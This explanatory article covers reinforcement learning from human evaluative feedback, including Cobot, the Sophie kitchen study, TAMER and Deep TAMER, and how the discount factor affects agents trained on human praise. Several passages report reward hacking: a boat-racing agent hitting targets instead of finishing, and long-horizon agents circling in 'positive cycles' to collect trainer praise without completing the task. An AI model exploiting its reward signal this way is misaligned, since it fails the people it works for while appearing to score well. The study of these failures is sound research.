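# Learning from human evaluative feedback and its connection to approval-directed AI safety proposals

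## Reinforcement learning, human feedback and the idea of approval

Learning from human evaluative feedback is a family of methods in which a person, called the trainer, watches an artificial agent act and judges how good its behaviour was, and the agent changes its behaviour in response. The judgement may be a number, a press of a "good" or "bad" button, or a choice between two examples of behaviour. These methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. Early experiments used chat programs and simulated robots, and the trainers often had no knowledge of programming.

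From 2014 on, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect their overseer to rate highest. Christiano wanted powerful agents that stay answerable to people, while researchers working on evaluative feedback wanted agents that lay people could teach quickly, but both used human judgement of actions as the training signal. How much do the two ideas share, and what does each have to assume about the people who do the judging?

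### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores that step. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the whole run, which can require giving up reward now for more later.

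Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, illustrates this with a column of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the top, in which the agent moves up or down one cell at a time. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The run ends when the agent enters cell 1 or cell 5. The agent should therefore go down.

The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from some moment on, usually with later rewards counted for less. If r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ the reward for the step after it and so on, the return is

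G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in cell 3 and walks straight down gets nothing for its first move and 1 for its second, a return of 0.9. From cell 2 the same walk takes one move more and returns 0.81. Discounting is what makes the short route better than the long one. With γ = 1 an agent in cell 3 loses nothing by going up first, since it can turn round and still collect the full 1. With γ = 0 the agent counts only the reward for its very next step, and the usual word for such an agent is myopic. It would step down from cell 4, but in cell 3 both moves score zero and it has no reason to prefer either.

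A myopic agent therefore fails in this world as it stands. It would succeed if a person rewarded every step in the right direction, and much of the later argument about human feedback depends on this.

Researchers also need a way to score states and actions by what follows from them. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

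A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average in that state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with chess. V is the score of a position for a player with fixed habits, Q is the score of the position together with the move about to be made, and the advantage is how much better that move is than the player's habitual play.

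Suppose the agent in the column is a beginner that chooses each move by tossing a coin, with γ = 0.9. The value of each cell is then the average of the expected returns from its two moves, so V(2) = 0.45 × V(3), V(4) = 0.5 + 0.45 × V(3), and V(3) = 0.45 × V(2) + 0.45 × V(4). Solving these equations gives about 0.170 for cell 2, 0.378 for cell 3 and 0.670 for cell 4. The table compares the beginner, in cell 3, with an agent that has learned to always go down.

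| In cell 3 | V | Q, down | Q, up | Advantage, down | Advantage, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing beginner | 0.378 | 0.603 | 0.153 | +0.225 | −0.225 |
| Agent that always goes down | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.171 |

Stepping down is the right move in both rows. Its Q value rises as the agent improves, because the agent now reliably finishes the journey. Its advantage falls to zero, because the move is no longer better than what the agent would do anyway. A person who presses "good" might be judging the move by its Q value, its advantage, or neither.

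### Tasks that people can recognise but not specify

One line of code can define the reward for the column of cells. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most real tasks are harder because the designer has to foresee every obstacle the agent could meet and decide in advance how it should trade one goal against another. In practice, designers write a reward function, look at the behaviour it produces, and then revise the function.

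Designers often see reward hacking, behaviour that earns high reward but fails to do what they wanted. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite an agent in a boat-racing game that learned that hitting special targets along the track earned more reward than heading for the finish. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly and never try to win.

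Anyone watching the boat would have known that it was not racing. People can often judge behaviour that they could not have defined beforehand, and evaluative feedback uses that ability directly. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, add that a trainer sometimes knows that an agent has done badly but cannot work out why. They also hoped that a person who already understands the task could shorten the learning process. Trial and error can take hundreds or thousands of attempts, which is tolerable in a simulation but not for a car that would have to hit road barriers to learn about them.

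People can also pass on such knowledge through demonstration or advice. In demonstration, the person performs the task, by remote control or with their own body, and the agent learns a policy from the recorded states and actions. In advice, as Knox and Stone use the word, the person suggests an action to take whenever some condition holds. Both carry more information than feedback, since pressing "bad" doesn't tell the agent what it should have done instead. But a person giving feedback only has to be able to watch, judge and send a signal, while a demonstrator has to be able to do the task. Most people can't fly a helicopter, and almost no one can operate a robot with more joints than a simple controller can handle. An adviser has to know which action was wrong and put the correction in a form the agent can use, which in 2009 usually meant a scripting or programming language.

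The meanings of "advice" and "feedback" are not entirely settled. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) classes feedback as one kind of advice and separates explicit feedback, such as a button press, from implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or tone of voice. The narrower usage, in which advice names an action and feedback grades one, keeps the practical difference between them clear.

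### Cobot in LambdaMOO

The simplest way to use a person's grade is to treat it as the reward and leave the rest of reinforcement learning unchanged. Cobot, which Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count among the first systems to include people in the learning loop, worked this way. It was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users talked, played word games and typed verbs to act out gestures. At first Cobot only answered questions and reported statistics about who talked to whom. In May 2000 Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gave it the ability to speak unprompted. They saw no point in writing rules for when it should do so, because the rules would have been inaccurate from the start and would have become outdated as users' tastes changed.

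Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a conversation topic in one of four ways, start a "roll call" (a LambdaMOO word game in which users chime in if they agree with a statement) in one of two ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot also accepted familiar gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker signals. Cobot attributed feedback to its most recent action, and the learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier states and actions, as it would with any reward. Some of the feedback was noise, because users occasionally rewarded replies unrelated to the nine actions.

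Isbell and colleagues kept a separate set of learned values for each user and blended those of whoever was in the room. This let Cobot learn faster from little data, and it kept a few enthusiasts from deciding how Cobot treated everyone else. Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, and about one in twenty received any feedback. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. For most users Cobot learned almost nothing, and its policy stayed close to choosing at random. For the most active trainer, with 594 feedback events, it learned to pick roll calls 99 per cent of the time, which matched what that person had been rewarding. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards this user's preferences when they entered the room.

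Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that would mean the agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues offered two other explanations. Users may have become irritated by actions they once enjoyed as the novelty wore off, and satisfied users may have stopped giving feedback. To support the second explanation, they cited two dedicated trainers who gave less and less feedback even though Cobot had learned their preferences well. Two people are weak evidence, and a trainer who has lost interest looks the same in the logs as one who is content. Either way, the method has a problem, because a person's silence can mean approval, boredom or absence, and a program that adds up rewards records all three as zero.

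### The virtual kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested the assumption behind systems of this kind, that a reward from a person works like any other reward. They built a video game in which a simulated robot called Sophie had to learn to bake a cake: put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had roughly 10,000 possible states. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values from experience, with a discount factor of γ = 0.75, so a reward four steps away counted for about a third of its full value. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave a reward of −1 and restarted the task.

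The 18 participants could communicate with Sophie only by dragging the mouse to send a number between −1 and 1. They could attach this message to an object by clicking on the object first. The algorithm ignored the attachment, which was included to reveal what people thought they were communicating. Seventeen participants successfully taught the task.

Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, many participants used them to guide what Sophie did next. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, to show Sophie what to pick up next. These rewards made no sense as praise, since an empty bowl on a shelf is no progress towards a cake. The learning algorithm could not use rewards as guidance, so it treated them as evaluations of the current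 situation.

Participants also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8 per cent on average). Most did so even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie had learned to do much right. Some said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people stopped giving negative feedback because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

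Given the Cobot results, the researchers expected feedback to tail off during a session. Instead, it increased over the first three quarters of training, and by then many participants were sending about one reward per action. The interviews suggest that people sent more once they noticed their messages were having an effect. The two findings need not conflict. Cobot's users were passing through a chat room over several months and had no obligation to train it, while Sophie's trainers came for a single session and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well the robot did afterwards. How much feedback people give seems to depend heavily on why they are taking part and on what they can see the learner doing.

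Thomaz and colleagues concluded that designers should change the algorithm to suit the teacher and proposed a separate mouse button for guidance. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) built guidance into the simulated robot and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study.

An ordinary reward function always returns the same number for the same action in the same state, and it never refers to future actions. In the LambdaMOO and kitchen experiments, by contrast, people's feedback changed with their interest and their picture of the learner, and some of it was about future actions. Both systems still learned something useful. But both treated the feedback as reward to be summed over time, and neither experiment tested whether the systems would have learned more by treating the same feedback as direct judgements of what they had just done.

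## TAMER: predicting the trainer's reward and acting on it at once

Knox and Stone (2008) described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an agent that treats each button press as a direct judgement of what it has just done. The agent learns to predict the feedback that each available action would get and takes the action with the highest prediction, whereas Cobot and Sophie added up feedback over time.

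### How the agent learns

Knox and Stone began by removing the reward function from the task. They kept the states, the actions and the rules for moving between states, but nothing in the task itself marks an outcome as good or bad. Sophie's algorithm, by contrast, added the trainer's messages to the penalties built into the kitchen. A TAMER agent playing Tetris never receives the game's score, so a trainer who preferred tall towers to cleared lines could teach it to build towers, provided its model could represent that preference.

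Knox and Stone then suppose that the trainer has a feedback function H(s, a), the number the trainer would send after seeing the agent take action a in state s. The agent sees only occasional samples of H and uses them to fit an estimate, Ĥ. This is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers to predict the answers for new ones. Here each example is a state and an action, and the answer is the trainer's feedback. Later researchers would call a learned function that predicts human feedback, like Ĥ, a reward model.

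In the Tetris and Mountain Car experiments Ĥ was a weighted sum. The program describes a state and action by a list of numbers f, called features, and holds a list of weights w, one for each feature. Its prediction is w · f, each feature times its weight, added together. When feedback h arrives, the program corrects the weights:

w ← w + α (h − w · f) f

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the trainer's feedback and the model's prediction of it. The step size α, often 0.01 or less, controls how much one press can change the weights.

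Suppose a Tetris piece raises the tallest column by one and creates two new holes beneath it, and these are the only two features, so f = (1, 2). With the weights at zero, the model predicts 0. The trainer presses "bad", so h = −1 and the error is −1. With α = 0.01, the weights become −0.01 for height and −0.02 for holes. The press lowers the predicted feedback for every placement that adds holes, including placements the trainer has never seen, so a few dozen presses can influence play on a board with more than 2²⁰⁰ possible configurations.

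If the trainer sends nothing, the program skips the update. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped because the agent is already good enough. If the program recorded silence as a grade of zero, every quiet minute would pull its predictions towards zero and shrink the difference between good moves and bad ones. Skipping the update avoids the problem Cobot had with satisfied users, but it also means the program ignores silence that a trainer intends as "acceptable".

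The agent will act as the trainer wishes if Ĥ ranks the actions correctly in each state, even if small steps and few samples keep its predictions far from the trainer's true numbers. Unlike most reinforcement learners, the agents in these experiments didn't try random actions to learn about them. Instead, if the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted reward eventually drops below that of another action, and the agent tries that one. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

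### Why the discount factor is zero

On a website accompanying their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explained how to turn a standard reinforcement-learning program into a TAMER agent. The modified program learns from the trainer's feedback instead of the task's reward, skips the update when there is no feedback, always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and no longer passes credit back to earlier steps. It also sets the discount factor γ to 0, which makes the agent myopic.

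Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) argue in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that the trainer has already weighed an action's long-term effects, so the feedback is a label for the action itself and the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback. They illustrate this with checkers. The game's own reward is zero until the end, so a learning algorithm has to work out which earlier moves deserved the credit or blame. A person watching may press "bad" straight after a move that costs no pieces, because they can see that it will lead to trouble.

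In the column of five cells, a trainer who grades each step can therefore lead even a myopic agent to the goal. The trainer has to look ahead instead of the algorithm.

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues compare human feedback to a noisy, slightly delayed sample of the return the trainer expects to follow from an action, which would make it an estimate of the Q value. A trainer might equally be judging the advantage, but the difference doesn't matter for TAMER as long as the trainer keeps to one standard throughout. The Q value and the advantage differ only by V(s), which is the same for every action in a given state, so they rank the actions identically.

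The agent also learns the trainer's mistakes. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the trainer may misunderstand the task or wrongly predict what the agent will do next. A checkers trainer who mistakes a clever sacrifice for a blunder will train the agent not to make it, and with the game's own reward removed, the agent has no other way to discover the error. In 2008 the case for γ = 0 rested on argument, since experiments comparing discount factors came later. The distinction between feedback and reward has lasted, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, treats it as the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods.

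### Working out which action the trainer meant

A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so the trainer can judge each placement while the next piece falls. In Mountain Car, a simulated car sits in a valley between two steep hills. Its engine is too weak to climb out directly, so it has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to reach the top. The car chooses an action about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time the trainer has seen an action, judged it and pressed a key, the car has taken several more.

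Knox and Stone handled the delay with probabilities. They assumed that each press refers to a single time step and gave each recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target. If p(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, a step that began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it gets

credit = ∫ p(x) dx, from x = e to x = b

For Mountain Car they assumed that the delay was uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, which gives a density of 1/0.4 = 2.5 across that range. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the credit works out as follows.

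| Step | Seconds before the press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit, because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet. The program then multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds the results and applies the usual update to this weighted sum. Suppose the trainer presses "good" (h = 1) and the model had predicted 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the three steps that share the credit. The weighted prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.35, so the error is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

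A trainer may be judging a whole run up the hill rather than one step of it. Knox and Stone expected this to do little harm, since TAMER already spreads credit over neighbouring steps. Feedback about the future is a bigger problem, because TAMER assigns credit only to past actions. Many of Sophie's trainers had rewarded objects they wanted her to pick up next, and Knox and colleagues gave the example of a dog owner who shouts "No!" when the dog is only looking at a cupcake. They saw no obvious way to divide credit between past and future actions. In the Mountain Car experiment, they handled this by telling trainers not to give feedback for anything that had not happened yet.

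### The Tetris and Mountain Car experiments

Five people with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science trained agents to play Tetris. The agent chose where each piece should land and represented the board with 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. Trainers pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative, several times if they felt strongly. The non-technical trainers heard instructions to let the player know "which moves you approve and disapprove". Knox and Stone measured success by the number of lines cleared, and compared their results with other researchers' published results for agents that learned from the game's own reward.

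| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy policy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The TAMER agents learned far faster than any other method in the table, but most of the others played far better in the long run. The last two methods, which search directly for a good policy, learn nothing in their first hundred games or more but eventually clear thousands of times as many lines as TAMER. TAMER's lead in speed was also a little less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Another version of the relational method cleared about 42 lines by game three, but it was discarded because its play had collapsed by game five.

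Most of the TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they could not make the agent any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning algorithm was limiting the agent, in particular through its fixed step size and simple weighted sum. Later results support this. Their 2010 demonstration paper, *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, reports anecdotally that an improved agent reached five to ten times the original score. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues used 46 features, and the agents trained by the 16 people in the standard condition averaged 926.5 lines.

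For Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa(λ), a standard method that learns action values from the task's own reward, here −1 for every time step until the car reaches the top. They tuned one Sarsa agent to do as well as possible over its first 3 episodes and another over its first 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the 20-episode agent for five episodes and then did about as well as it did. Over the whole run, they took fewer time steps in total than either. Agents with the five best trainers did better than both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode one. Knox and Stone chose these trainers by their results, so luck probably explains part of the gap between the two groups.

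Episode counts leave out some of the effort that went into both the TAMER and Sarsa agents. The TAMER trainers first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route, then had a practice run. The Sarsa agents needed fifty or more rounds of tuning.

Nine trainers for Tetris and nineteen for Mountain Car are enough to establish that people can teach these two tasks with two keys and no reward function. Some of them can do it without knowing how to program, as at least a quarter of the trainers on each task did not. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, but Knox and Stone warned that comparing such groups would take much more data. The averages are also fragile. One Tetris game of 809 lines visibly raised the mean of all nine trainers for game nine.

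Knox and colleagues later had 79 students train Tetris agents, some of which were designed to make worse moves at times during training. When the researchers tested what the agents had learned, 23 cleared between 0 and 1 lines per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and only two cleared between 5 and 20. Training had mostly either worked well or failed, so hardly any agent performed close to the average. Li and colleagues found a similar spread when they compared three training interfaces, with 16 to 19 people using each. Differences of about 300 lines per game from the standard interface were not statistically significant.

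Larger studies followed. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, 352 of them children, train agents to play a version of Super Mario. The agents learned from both adults' and children's feedback, which is much firmer evidence that TAMER works for the general public than the 2009 experiments provided.

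### Rising standards and late results

Knox and Stone doubted that H stays constant during training. Knox and colleagues imagine someone training a dog to touch a circle on a wall. The trainer first rewards the dog for going near the wall, later only for touching it, and later still only for touching it high up. The same action in the same state can therefore earn a reward early in training but not later, and H(s, a) can't represent this change because it doesn't take time or the dog's skill as inputs. They had not tested this idea. Their supporting evidence was that Cobot's users gave less feedback over time, which boredom would explain just as well.

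As a precaution, they chose learning algorithms in which new feedback gradually overrides old. This helps if the trainer keeps correcting the agent, but if the trainer's standards change, the new feedback can overwrite good behaviour. This problem came up again when researchers tried TAMER on a robot.

The other doubt is whether a person can tell within a second or so if an action was good, as the case for γ = 0 assumes. Knox and Stone left open how TAMER would have to change for tasks where part of the behaviour is out of sight or the results come late. In Tetris nothing is hidden, and a bad placement looks bad at once. Financial investment, which they mention as a field where trial and error is too expensive, is harder. A poor investment can look sensible for years, and the trainer's initial "good" will have shaped the model in the meantime. With γ = 0, the eventual financial loss doesn't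 change the model's rating of the decision that caused it unless the trainer later sees a similar decision and judges it differently.

### Deep TAMER

In the original experiments, the designers chose the features, so they had to know, for example, that holes matter in Tetris. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) removed that step by replacing the weighted sum of features with a deep neural network that works from the screen image. The task was the Atari game Bowling, in which the player moves a bowler up or down, releases the ball and can make it swerve once on its way to the pins. The highest possible score is 270, and reinforcement-learning programs that had trained for days scored between 35 and 70.

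The input was the two most recent frames, or 51,200 numbers, and a trainer cannot give enough feedback to teach a network to read images from scratch. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the first part of the network beforehand, without human feedback. Using frames from random play, this part learned to compress each pair into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild the frames. During the training session, only a small network had to learn. It used the 100 numbers to predict the trainer's feedback for each of the four possible actions.

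The program also reused feedback by storing every press and updating the network from this store every ten time steps, as well as whenever a new press arrived, about once every 25 steps. A press could come 0.2 to 4 seconds after the behavior it judged, so at 20 frames per second it covered about 76 frames. As in the original TAMER, the agent was myopic and took whichever action had the highest predicted feedback.

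Nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15, typically giving around 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents passed the trainers' own mean score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents outplayed their trainers. Original TAMER, tested with five trainers on the same images, did not learn anything useful, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms in the same 15 minutes.

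The six trainers matter more than the record score because they taught the game to a higher standard than they could play it, which supports Knox and Stone's earlier argument that judging takes less skill than doing. The evidence is still only one game and nine trainers, and two games are a rough measure of how well anyone bowls. Bowling also suits the method, because its score changes rarely but a person can see that the bowler is standing in the wrong place before the ball is released. Warnell and colleagues think the rare score changes are probably why ordinary reinforcement learning does so badly at the game.

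Deep TAMER became a common baseline for research on real-time human feedback. The original version must compare every possible action, so it can't handle tasks where actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles. *GUIDE* (2024) and *CREW* (2024) both avoid this by training a second network to produce the action with the highest predicted feedback. *CREW* tested its version with 50 trainers and calls this the largest experiment so far on real-time human-guided training, although the museum study had eleven times as many trainers.

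## What happened when agents maximised human reward over the long run

TAMER used a discount factor of zero on the argument that the trainer has already looked ahead, so the agent doesn't need to. In a series of experiments from 2012 on, Knox and Stone tested this by building agents that also looked ahead (*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, 2014). Other researchers had already chosen fairly short horizons without comparing the alternatives. Cobot used γ = 0.7 and Sophie γ = 0.75, while agents that learn from programmed rewards rarely use a value below 0.9.

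### Why praise can keep an agent from finishing

People who train agents tend to praise more than they blame. About 70 per cent of the rewards in the virtual kitchen were positive, and Knox and Stone found the same tendency in the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

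Generous praise does a myopic agent no harm as long as the best action gets the most of it. But if an agent adds up future reward and the task ends at the goal, reaching the goal also ends the supply of praise. Suppose an agent stands next to the goal. Finishing earns +2 and ends the task. Stepping back earns −0.5, and stepping forward again earns +1. If the agent steps back and forth for ever, its return is

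(−0.5 + γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.95 this comes to (−0.5 + 0.95) / (1 − 0.9025), or about 4.6.

| γ | Return from finishing | Return from circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 2 | no upper limit |

The myopic agent finishes, while the agent with γ = 0.95 circles forever. A larger reward for finishing would get the agent to finish at γ = 0.95 if it exceeded 4.6, but at γ = 1 no finite reward is large enough. The trainer could also punish the backward step as heavily as they reward the forward one. However, a trainer who grades one step at a time has no reason to check the total reward across steps.

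A loop like this, which returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward, is called a positive cycle. In the late 1990s, researchers described such loops in programmed reward functions. Knox and Stone later connected them to the way people give praise.

### Circling in Mountain Car and in a maze

For the Mountain Car experiment, Knox and Stone took the feedback that 19 people had given in the earlier TAMER study and fitted a fixed reward model to each person's record. They then trained a reinforcement-learning agent on each model for 4,000 episodes, at 15 discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the agent spent 400 time steps per episode without reaching the top of the hill. The same happened with 18 of the models at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and each kept repeating roughly the same loop of movements.

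For each of the 19 models, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per episode than the agent with γ = 0. The γ = 1 agents drove well at first but got worse with practice, some much sooner than others. One weakness of this experiment is that the 19 people had been training a myopic agent and may have adapted their feedback to it.

The next experiment removed that weakness. Knox and Stone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a 30-cell maze. The shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key to give reward and another to give punishment, and each trainer's agent was randomly assigned a discount factor (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped once the agent had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. After the researchers discarded unusable sessions,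 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor.

The agent, VI-TAMER, learned a reward model Ĥ much as TAMER does, although it counted silence as a reward of zero. It also had a map of the maze, and it worked out the value of each cell by repeating the update

V(s) ← the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a

where s′ is the cell that action a leads to. It did this for all 30 cells about 40 times per move, so its plan was usually close to the best one for its current reward model. When it failed, poor planning was therefore an unlikely cause.

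The agents did worse as the discount factor rose. Fewer agents reached the water five times with γ = 1 than with γ = 0 (p < 0.001). The drop from γ = 0 was also statistically significant at γ = 0.9, but not at γ = 0.7. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive cycle. Even among the trainers who gave more punishment than reward, half created one.

In each group, any agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those that did. Trainers were also more negative at higher discount factors. At γ = 0 all of them gave more reward than punishment, but at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. The trainers may have been adapting to their agents, or the circling agents may have made more mistakes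 to punish.

Researchers had already described loops in which agents exploited programmed rewards in the 1990s. These experiments are an early controlled record of agents exploiting human feedback. The maze experiment varied only the discount factor and kept the same task and planning method. The Mountain Car experiment also kept the same reward models, and agents with a longer horizon collected more reward but did the task worse.

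The agents were not deceiving their trainers. They had no model of what a trainer knew or believed, and could find a positive cycle just by adding up predicted rewards. In the maze, they circled in full view of people who could punish them for it. In Mountain Car, there was nobody to deceive, because the trainers had finished giving feedback years before.

### Whether people mean feedback as reward

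A person might give a reward either as an incentive, which the learner will want more of, or as a message that an action was right. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used positive cycles to tell the two apart, because only someone setting incentives has a reason to avoid creating a cycle.

Ho and colleagues showed 39 people a virtual yard of nine tiles, in which a dog had to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house, keeping off the four garden tiles. Each participant saw 24 different dogs make one move each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with "doing nothing" in the middle. The researchers then added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that followed the path, cut down through the garden and returned to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the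 39 people. Most participants expected dogs to take the future into account, since 92 per cent said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as someone using feedback to communicate would. Another 17 judged the tile the dog was on instead of its move, and praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Only one person's feedback suited a learner that maximises reward. Judging tiles is also a problem for myopic agents (γ = 0), which have no basis for choosing between steps towards the house and steps away from it if both earn the same praise.

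In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The researchers scripted the dog's moves so that it improved regardless of the feedback, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop. The total feedback for the loop averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 people. Participants also gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved. TAMER's designers had suspected that trainers' standards rise, and this is better evidence for that than the decline in Cobot's feedback, because boredom is a less likely explanation over eight short game days.

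In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 80 people. Half used a scale of physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits, and half used a scale of scolding and praise. The scale made no detectable difference, and 71 of the 80 people created at least one positive cycle. A longer version of the second experiment had a more mixed result. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, 41 trainers still rewarded the individual steps along the path, but they gave the loop an average total of +0.19. This is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the praise no longer clearly outweighed the punishment.

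Three more experiments, with 180 people each, used programs that actually learned from the feedback. Some maximised total reward, and others treated each response as evidence of which action the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path. But the reward-maximising programs often kept collecting praise there without entering the house, and their teachers did not stop this by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps. The result was similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog. A simulated teacher could train every program by giving a large reward only for finishing and punishing wrong moves, but people didn't teach this way.

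These experiments compared people's responses to the same correct steps, which tests adaptation more cleanly than the balance of praise and blame in the maze. They make it more likely that much of the extra punishment in the maze was for extra mistakes. They also support treating feedback as a label for an action, as TAMER does, at least for many trainers. However, all the learners were virtual, and real dogs and children may interpret rewards differently.

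### Tasks that continue after the goal

If people keep giving feedback in the same way, designers can change the task instead. In 2013 Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, repeated the maze experiment with one difference. When the agent reached the water, it went straight back to the start, and its planner treated this as another move in a single endless run, so reaching the goal now gave the agent access to more praise.

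In the earlier example, suppose that finishing returns the agent to a start three steps from the goal, and that the first two steps each earn +1. With γ = 0.95, finishing repeatedly is worth about 27, compared with 4.6 for circling. The change also helps more generally, because adding the same amount to every reward cannot change the best plan in an endless task, where every plan collects it at every step, whereas in a task that ends, slower plans collect it more often. The change doesn't rule out every bad loop, since one that earned more per step than the full route could still be worth more.

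This time there were 107 usable trainers, with 20 to 23 for each discount factor. Success rates were similar for every γ below 1, and the γ = 0.99 group had the largest share of agents that reached the water five times. Knox and Stone describe this as the first consistent success in training a far-sighted agent with live human reward.

In the maze as the trainers had taught it, the far-sighted agents had no significant advantage over the myopic ones. Their advantage appeared when the researchers changed the task for agents that had learned the route, without giving them more feedback. The researchers first started the agents from each of ten cells that were not on the best route. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the best route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 found another route, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and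 none at γ = 0.7 or γ = 0.

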